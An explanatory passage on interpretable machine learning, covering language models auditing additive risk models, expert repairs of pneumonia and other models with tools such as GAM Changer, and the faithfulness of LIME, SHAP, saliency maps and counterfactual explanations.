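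Some researchers have tried to save experts' time by giving the graphs to a language model. An EBM suits this because its graphs can be written out exactly as lists of ranges and values. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize the graphs of a pneumonia model one at a time, then asked it to combine the summaries into a list of surprising patterns.

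GPT-4 listed six features. It flagged impossible negative values for albumin (a blood protein) and the fall in risk at creatinine levels above 5. It suggested that risk might fall because there were few patients with such high creatinine or because they received more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer accurate and potentially useful.

The rest of the list is less convincing. GPT-4 called it surprising that risk falls as systolic blood pressure rises, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in patients with pneumonia. The list also omits asthma. If this model had an asthma term, as Caruana and colleagues' model of the same data did, GPT-4 either left out the best-known fault in these records or ranked it below a pattern that doctors expect.

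GPT-4 also made an arithmetic mistake in an answer that Lengerich and colleagues, who tested it, call correct. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it read 0.29 from the age graph, converted that to a probability and answered 57.2%. But 0.29 is only age's contribution to the log odds. Adding the baseline of about −2.11 gives −1.82, or a risk of about 14%.

In a follow-up, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how well two language models read 31 graphs:

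| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a value from the graph | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a graph that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also described 9 of 50 other graphs as only rising or only falling when they were not. Bordt and colleagues call most of these honest mistakes, because the graphs were nearly monotonic. The mistakes could still matter to a reviewer, since a small dip in an otherwise rising curve may be the effect of a treatment.

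A language model may also repeat text from its training data instead of describing the graph. GPT-3.5 listed five surprises in a pneumonia model it had not been shown, while GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs. To test GPT-4 further, Bordt and colleagues turned some graphs upside down. For a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4 correctly reported that the graph showed men were more likely to survive and called this counterintuitive. For a model that identifies a species of iris, it described the reversed pattern correctly but, in the passage they quote, only recommended checking it with an expert.

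These models are now old. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra on a harder task. Astra saw no graphs and could only send a model data for invented patients and receive predictions. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, two of them EBMs, and made 24 copies with one planted fault each. In each copy, a subgroup's predicted risk was too low, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point. Astra examined every model three times without knowing which had faults.

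Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, usually in well under half an hour, and nearly always listed it first. All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the weakest risk factor, whose average effect on the log odds was 0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data is weaker, at about 0.22, so Astra might miss a fault of that size.

The instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, which made the task easier than a real review. Liu and Yang wrote a simple script to check for these three kinds, and it found all 24 faults. The script also had a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them.

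Astra's long lists would be a problem for the people who read them. In an EBM, it reported an average of 22.5 problems per run, mostly small steps, which are unavoidable in a model built from step functions. Across all the models, 60% of the checkable reports failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on models with no planted fault, and in 11 of these runs Liu and Yang could not find the first listed problem in the model.

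The language model was even less reliable about what the patterns mean for patients. Liu and Yang had it list unexpected relationships in the eight clean models and tested 601 of them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Liu and Yang suggest using a language model to propose problems and a program to check each one against the model before a person reads it. The check is easy for an EBM because its graphs give the exact values. Somebody would still need to supply outside knowledge, such as the fact that the Münster laboratory had changed its PTT test.

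### What the law asks for

The European and American provisions that deal most directly with people's ability to understand and question such systems concern those who use a model's output. Neither requires anyone to review the model's graphs beforehand, as in Münster. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard it when necessary. In the United States, software that gives doctors recommendations can fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

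## How can a pattern that experts reject be repaired?

The reviewers in Münster could only remove a bad graph. Caruana (2017) argues that an expert must be able to edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. This is technically easy in an additive model, because changing one graph leaves the others unchanged. A team can set a term to zero, redraw part of its graph, or force the graph to rise or fall steadily. It can also train a new model after dropping the feature, adding a missing one, or collecting other data. Different repairs can give the same patient very different predictions.

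### How an effect survives its repair

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia so intensively that their log odds of death are 0.6 lower than those of otherwise similar patients. Suppose also that every asthmatic in the records uses an inhaler and nobody else does. The two features then carry the same information, and an EBM gives each about half of the effect. For an asthmatic whose other features imply a risk of 10%, the repairs have these results:

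| Repair | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Odds multiplied by | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 0 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Drop asthma and retrain | none | −0.6 | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| Retrain, but forbid asthma to lower the risk | 0 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| Set both terms to zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 10% |

Setting the asthma term to zero removes only half of the effect. The flat asthma graph makes the model look repaired, but the model still predicts 26% lower odds of death for a patient with asthma than for a similar patient without it.

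Dropping asthma and retraining doesn't achieve even that, because inhaler use still identifies the asthmatics and the new model puts the full −0.6 on the inhaler term. In real records, inhaler use would match asthma less closely, since some people use inhalers for other lung diseases. The inhaler term would then take over only part of the effect, and it would wrongly lower the predicted risk for those other patients.

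A reviewer can stop this leak by setting both the asthma and inhaler terms to zero, but only if they know that inhaler use is associated with asthma. This also removes any other information that inhaler use might provide about a patient's risk.

### Forcing a graph to rise or fall

For a continuous feature such as age, experts often know the direction of the effect but not its exact shape. They can then make the graph monotone, so that it only rises or only falls. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a page of the software's documentation, does this to the age graph of a trained EBM with a single command.

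The usual method is isotonic regression, which finds the monotone graph closest to the original and gives more weight to ranges with many patients. If the graph should rise but one step is higher than the next, the method replaces both with their weighted average. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 in three equally large groups become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

This raises the third group's risk but lowers the second group's, which can be a mistake if treatment caused the dip. In the earlier hypothetical example, risk reached 15% just below the value at which doctors start a treatment, then dropped to 8%. Isotonic regression would lower the 15%, although that figure was correct for untreated patients. Raising the predicted risk for treated patients to 15% would be safer.

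In *Monotone models*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user called Garve asked InterpretML's developers to enforce monotonicity during training rather than edit the graph afterwards. Garve objected that editing only alters what the model has learned. Programs such as XGBoost already enforced monotonicity during training by rejecting any split that went in the wrong direction.

The developers, Caruana among them, replied that correlated features tend to undo such a constraint. If the data contain two copies of a feature and the modeller constrains only one, the model undoes the constraint through the other (fourth row of the table above). Garve answered that correlated features cause trouble in any model and that users should deal with them beforehand. Another user, who worked in a regulated business, needed every feature to be monotone, and Caruana agreed that constraints during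 training are best in that case.

InterpretML now offers both methods. Its developers almost always recommend editing after training, unless the modeller is certain that the true relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems. They also warn that after someone corrects a feature's graph, a heat map that includes the feature can still break the corrected pattern.

Constraints that agree with the data usually reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained versions of three boosted-tree programs on five sets of credit data. The constraints reduced AUC by between about zero and 2.9%. The worst results were on the Polish bankruptcy data, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 features and the error in the predicted probabilities grew by about 13%.

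Koklev then reversed the constraints in XGBoost so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the risk of default. The average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev suggests that modellers reconsider any constraint that lowers AUC as much as a reversed one. This advice is sensible for income and debt, but it would discourage modellers from correcting a treatment effect. Asthmatics do die less often in hospital records, so a constraint that asthma must raise the risk would look wrong by this test.

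### The risk if the patient goes home

The admission decision requires the patient's risk of dying if sent home, which no row in the table gives. The 10% in the last row is the risk for a similar patient without asthma who gets the usual care for such patients. Weld (2018) warns in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that the unrepaired model would dramatically underestimate the risk for an asthmatic who had not had the usual treatment. If the risk at home were 25%, as in the invented example at the start, the asthma and inhaler terms would have to add up to +1.1 instead of −0.6. An expert could draw that on the graphs, but would have to get the number from a source other than these records.

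Weld proposes adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had seen the patient recently. After retraining, that feature would probably account for the benefit of the care, and asthma by itself would raise the predicted risk. This requires records of asthmatics both with and without such care. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, the model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care.

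Records of asthmatics whom doctors sent home would help, but their death rate applies to other asthmatics only if, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice between home and hospital was unrelated to how ill they were. Doctors probably sent home the patients who looked well, for reasons that nobody recorded, so the rate would underestimate the risk for the rest. The smaller pneumonia dataset from 2005 included people treated at home, so researchers could attempt this comparison with it, but only for the kinds of patients whom doctors were willing to send home. Random assignment would make the assumption unnecessary, but Cooper and colleagues had ruled it out as unethical.

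A team could also take the effect of treatment from another study. If a trial had found that intensive care cuts the odds of death to a fifth, the 5.7% risk in the example would be about 23% without intensive care. This assumes that the treatment works equally well for the trial's patients and for asthmatics with pneumonia.

### GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM CHANGER*, presented a prototype that lets doctors edit an additive model without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe how physicians and data scientists used a later version. The program shows one graph at a time in a web browser. The user selects part of the graph and can then:

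- drag the scores up or down
- replace them with a straight line
- make them rise or fall steadily by isotonic regression
- set them all to the score at the left or right end of the selection, or to their average
- set them to zero.

Three panels show the consequences of an edit. One reports accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the graph, or for a group such as women. Another saves a snapshot of the model after each edit, with the time and a comment, so that users can return to an earlier version.

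The third panel shows which other features set the affected patients apart. For each feature, the program compares how often each value occurs among the selected patients and among all patients, then lists the features with the largest differences first. In the invented example, selecting the asthmatics would put inhaler use near the top of the list. The panel helps the reviewer find a leak, but they still have to open the inhaler graph and decide what to do about it.

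Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. They changed the asthma score from −0.2, the value given in their prototype paper, to zero, which raises an asthmatic's predicted odds of death by about 22%. They call this edit conservative because asthmatics may be at higher risk than average, and they want further experiments to determine whether the model needs another adjustment.

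They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in a sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so someone watching only that figure would hardly have noticed the edit. The panel of related features showed that the 28 were disproportionately women.

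The age graph also had a sudden rise between 86 and 87, and the researchers replaced the scores from 81 to 87 with a straight line. They reported the rise as a 4.89% increase in the predicted likelihood of death, but they may have converted the age score to a probability without adding the intercept. If so, the jump is about 0.2 in log odds, or 2.5 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 14%. They say they made the edit for safety, because patients aged 81 to 86 might otherwise miss care they need. However, they had no evidence that the model underestimated these patients' risk, and the jump has several possible causes, some of which would reflect a real change in risk.

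Another physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure than for those with moderately low pressure. Only 19 of 5,000 sampled children had a pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk for this group anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, so an expert there might edit in the opposite direction.

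The physician wanted the risk to rise with breathing rate, without dips, but rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau. The plateau fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but rarely need sepsis treatment. Isotonic regression removed the dips and kept the plateau. The team planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but the 2022 paper reports no results from its use.

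In the user evaluation, seven data scientists each spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. All seven had seen patterns in their own work that made no sense. Two had to remove them because lenders must give loan applicants an explanation, and two others edited their models to match what physicians or business partners expected. The researchers recruited the participants through the issue board of the InterpretML software, so they already liked additive models. Nobody tested whether the participants' edits made the model better.

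### Two models corrected by experts

The earthquake model of Hsiao and colleagues shows that an expert correction can have a large downside. The model predicted that the ground was less likely to spread sideways where the groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. This contradicts physics, because shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil saturated and able to liquefy. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had spread at just two of them.

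The researchers fitted smooth, monotone curves to the parts they trusted in the graphs for groundwater and shaking. They drew a single step for distance to the river, because a riverbank gives only nearby soil room to move. They also corrected three heat maps by replacing the cells that differed most from what the new curves implied. They left elevation alone because it has no clear physical meaning, although the heat map for elevation and shaking had been the most important term in the model.

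| Test result | Original model | Edited model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading where none had occurred. One such site was 90 metres from the river and had shaken hard. The edit changed the contribution of the heat map for those two features to the site's score from −3.7 to +3.2. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason, and that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had protected the site.

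If they are right, adding soil type would repair the model better than redrawing the graphs. The edited model might still do better in another earthquake on different soil, but they tested it only on data from the original earthquake. The method may also cause part of the loss. The new heat-map cells are sums of single-feature effects that the model already adds elsewhere, so it counts those effects twice.

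Expert changes reduced performance less in a study of a Belgian offshore wind farm. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to decide when the farm should produce more or less than it had announced. They then trained an EBM to imitate the network and used expert knowledge to cut the EBM from 15 terms to 7.

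One rejected term made the farm keep deviating from its schedule in the same direction. This is reasonable if the farm has cut its output on purpose, but the deviation can also come from a bad wind forecast. The researchers replaced the term with a heat map of the deviation and the forecast error. They kept another odd pattern, an unusually strong cut in output when the price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, after finding in the data that such prices were more likely to end up negative.

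The smaller model explained 57% of the variation in the network's decisions, compared with 61% for the full one. The average cost of deviating from the schedule rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour, or to €0.58 when training gave more weight to valuable decisions. Without any control it was €3.22. Bruninx and colleagues tested the controller in a simulator rather than on the real farm. The simulator recalculates the price after each action with the Belgian grid operator's formula, so they could estimate the cost of a policy that nobody had tried. Doctors have no comparable formula for calculating what would happen to a patient with asthma who was sent home.

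### Can experts edit their own errors into a model?

One of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The evaluation gives some support to this worry. The loan model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than those with a little more, and one suggested task was to raise their score. Five of the seven participants thought the pattern made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to make the relationship monotone and the other because a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked a finance expert first.

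Test accuracy can't settle such disagreements, because a justified correction of the asthma pattern lowers it and an expert's mistake may lower it too. The clinicians whom Gennatas and colleagues surveyed were wrong about some risks. For example, they underestimated the danger of high urea and might have edited it out of a correct graph.

GAM Changer's main safeguards are that it records edits and requires users to review and confirm every edit before saving the model. The participant who had raised the worry thought the record would also help auditors. Wang and colleagues concede that these safeguards don't prevent someone from introducing a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose, and call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edited models.

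Another participant considered it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected trends. But retraining also lets the modeller's expectations decide which patterns are kept. Unless the team saves the rejected models, a later reviewer can't see what they contained, whereas an edit in GAM Changer leaves the original graph available for comparison.

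## How are a black box's single predictions explained, and are the explanations faithful?

A neural network or a large ensemble of trees has no graphs that an expert can redraw to correct it, as an additive model does. To find out why such a model gave one patient a high risk, people use a post hoc explanation. According to Weld, this lets a team explain whichever model predicts best, but the explanation differs from the way the model works, so users can't be sure that it leaves out nothing important.

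Consider an invented black box that predicts the risk of death from two findings, raised urea in the blood and kidney failure. A hospital applies it to 24 patients, and every patient with kidney failure also has raised urea:

| Findings | Patients | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 16 | 0.03 |
| Raised urea only | 5 | 0.18 |
| Kidney failure only | 0 | 0.07 |
| Both | 3 | 0.34 |

The average prediction is 0.10, and a patient with both findings gets 0.34. Anyone can understand this model from the table, but with 40 yes-or-no findings the table would have about a trillion rows. An explanation has to summarise those rows, and methods differ in how they do it.

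### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a model can be complicated overall and still behave almost linearly near one case. The program works as follows:

1. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image.
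2. It creates many variants by removing parts at random. In an image, it greys out the patches.
3. It gets the black box's prediction for every variant.
4. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few parts to these predictions. The weights of that model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

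Here f is the black box, x is the original case, z is a variant and z′ lists the parts of x that z keeps. D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω rules out any model that uses more than K parts. The program first selects K parts with the lasso, a kind of regression that gives most features a weight of zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

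For the patient with both findings, there are only four variants. Suppose LIME samples each equally often and halves a variant's weight for every finding removed. The fitted coefficients are then 0.23 for raised urea and 0.12 for kidney failure. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth instead, they are 0.26 and 0.15, and if all variants are weighted equally, 0.21 and 0.10. The user has to choose σ, which controls this weighting, and the patient's record doesn't show which choice is right. The fitted line is also valid only near this patient. With halved weights, it predicts a risk of −2% for somebody with neither finding.

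Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. People can recognise this shortcut without knowing much about religion.

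Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal that it uses the colour. If a model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear explanation will be faithful, although LIME can measure and report how well its linear model fits. LIME samples its variants at random, so two runs may produce different lists. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations have several sources of uncertainty.

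### Shapley values and SHAP

In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions and called the result SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is this patient's prediction minus the average prediction, here 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24.

The calculation starts as if nothing were known about the patient, so the prediction is the average, 0.10. It then reveals the findings one at a time and records how the prediction changes. When only raised urea is known, the program has to fill in kidney failure. One way is to draw its value from all 24 patients, of whom 3 have it, which gives 3/24 × 0.34 + 21/24 × 0.18 = 0.20. When only kidney failure is known, the same procedure gives 8/24 × 0.34 + 16/24 × 0.07 = 0.16. How much each finding adds depends on the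 order, so the program averages over both orders:

| Order | Raised urea adds | Kidney failure adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urea first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Kidney failure first | 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The two attributions add up to 0.24. For M features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

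where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to write a prediction as a sum of feature contributions that has three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes zero, and if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its contribution doesn't fall. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses particular weights. These weights are highest for variants in which nearly all or nearly none of the features are known, so a variant can get a high weight without being close to the patient.

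Each added feature doubles the number of sets of features. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of sets.

### Filling in an unknown feature

Lundberg and Lee's proof leaves open what f(S) should be when a feature is unknown, because most models can't make a prediction from half a record. Their own definition draws the unknown features from patients who match the known ones. To make the calculation practical, they then suggest assuming that features are independent, which amounts to drawing from all patients. A team can also compare the patient with a fixed reference case, such as someone with neither finding. For the patient with both findings, these choices give:

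| How the program fills in an unknown finding | Only urea known | Only kidney failure known | Attribution to urea | Attribution to kidney failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From all patients | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| From patients who match | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| As absent | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the contributions add up to 0.31 instead of 0.24, because the reference case has a risk of 0.03. The model and the patient are the same in every row, yet kidney failure is the more important finding in one row and the less important one in the others.

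Drawing from all patients uses the prediction of 0.07 for someone with kidney failure and normal urea, which was never tested in training because no such patient exists. Drawing from matching patients avoids this, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model receives both asthma and inhaler use but uses only inhaler use, which lowers the log odds by 0.6. In the data, 10% of patients have asthma, and all of them use inhalers, but nobody else does. If the program draws from all patients, inhaler use gets −0.54 and asthma gets 0 for a patient with asthma. If it draws from matching patients, each gets −0.27, because knowing that a patient has asthma reveals that they use an inhaler.

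The SHAP value of 0 more accurately describes what the model computes. A doctor looking for the old asthma fault may find the nonzero value more useful, because it puts asthma on the list. A report that gives SHAP values without saying how the program filled in unknown features is therefore hard to interpret.

Another quick approximation replaces an unknown feature with its average. In the pneumonia data, 91% of heart rates are stored as zero, so the average would be far below 40 beats a minute. A model's prediction for such a rate explains little about ordinary patients.

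### Saliency maps

For an image classifier, the usual explanation is a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class would change if pixel x became slightly brighter. The program computes this for every pixel and displays large values as bright spots.

Gradients can be misleading when a network is already very sure of its answer. A small change to any one pixel then barely affects the score, even if the network needs that part of the image. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often all black, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the real image:

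IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The baseline has the same role as the filled-in values in SHAP. If it is black, any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, because x − x̄ is zero there. On a chest X-ray, where air is dark, such a map would understate how much the network relied on a dark area.

Other methods change the appearance of the map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels and highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines its fine detail with Grad-CAM's regions. Rudin objects to all of these maps because they show at best which parts of the image the network used.

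### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the general form: the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so the program looks for the case x′ closest to the original input x among those with the other result.

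If a hospital sends everybody with a predicted risk above 0.20 to intensive care, the patient with both kidney failure and raised urea would fall below the limit without the kidney failure (0.18) or without the raised urea (0.07). The second change describes a patient who doesn't exist, because it leaves kidney failure with normal urea. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original, and recommends giving people several different counterfactuals.

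For photographs, the same search finds adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes that make a network assign a different label. These changes reveal little about how the network recognises ordinary images, so the 2017 paper calls for more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

A reviewer can easily check a counterfactual by feeding the altered case to the model. In the invented asthma example from the discussion of repairs, a doctor would learn that the same patient without asthma would have a predicted risk of 7.6% instead of 5.7%, and would see at once that asthma absurdly lowers the prediction. But a program that searches for the smallest change might alter the patient's age and leave asthma out. The 2017 paper makes this point about race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves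 race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of it. To find systematic bias, the paper recommends large-scale statistical analysis rather than explanations of single decisions.

### Does the map depend on the network?

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird, but it may not show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and redrawing the map each time. A map that reflects the learned weights should change considerably. They ran the test on a large network trained on photographs and on smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

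They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Large change | Large change |
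| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Change, with more scattered regions |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the bird still visible, signs scrambled | Outline of the digit still visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still highlighted most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the test with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. An outline matches the object in the picture, so such a map looks plausible whether or not the network works.

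*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results by finding that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the task and the data. It used images that contained two objects and separate networks trained to recognise one or the other, so the map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified test. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the 2018 results suggest, at least when an image contains several things that a network could use.

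Developers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports it for HiT, an image classifier whose developers designed it to be readable patch by patch. The maps changed considerably when they randomised the weights, and they took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong region.

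### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all ignored differences in the numerical values, because LIME's weights and SHAP's contributions are on different scales.

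Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of explanation A ∩ top k of explanation B| / k

If two lists of five features have three in common, their agreement is 0.6. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed for every kind of model and data.

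They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the urea example, LIME's 0.23 and 0.12 and SHAP's 0.14 and 0.10 are all correct, and they differ because they compare the patient with different things. The danger is in how people choose between explanations. One interviewee saw one explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against denial, and concluded that the prediction could be trusted only with the first. But both explained the same prediction, so choosing the more sensible explanation doesn't make the model any better. A doctor who chose this way between two explanations of the pneumonia network would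 discard the one that showed asthma lowering the risk.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. The user then does not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper does not judge whether such explanations make a model transparent. It treats them as one signal to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking the model.

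### What an attribution can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether somebody who knows a feature's attribution for one case can work out how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline cases.
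- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, with some baseline cases outside the range of interest. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

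Suppose that a reviewer wants to know whether the predicted risk is rising or falling at the patient's value. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling risk, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one when the risk is rising, both for the model on which the reviewer does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that whatever rule the reviewer uses to interpret the attribution,

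specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing.

If a model's only feature is creatinine, the attribution to creatinine has to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. For a patient with a creatinine of 5, a predicted risk of 0.30 and an average of 0.10 give an attribution of 0.20. The attribution is the same whether the curve rises steeply at 5 or falls there because doctors start treatment, as long as it passes through 0.30 and has the same average. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

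The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. For a family of simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with random a, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. For twenty test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features it was most sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. The image test changed single pixels, which a radiologist would never ask about, and no method did much better than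 chance on it.

Despite this result, SHAP can still help find a fault like the asthma rule. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features such as asthma, and SHAP is designed to show how a feature moved a prediction compared with other patients, which is what a reviewer wants to know. The theorem also assumes that the reviewer sees the attribution for only one case. If a team plots a feature's SHAP values for many patients against the feature's value, the plot can show a rise, a fall or a sudden dip. For an additive model with no pair terms, drawing unknown features from all patients reproduces the shape functions exactly, though the model provides those without SHAP.

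Correlated features remain a problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions if the data contain one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups. In the urea example, the two ways of drawing from patients divide 0.24 differently between urea and kidney failure, but both give the pair that total. Somebody still has to decide which features form a group, and for asthma and inhalers that takes the same medical knowledge as repairing the model.

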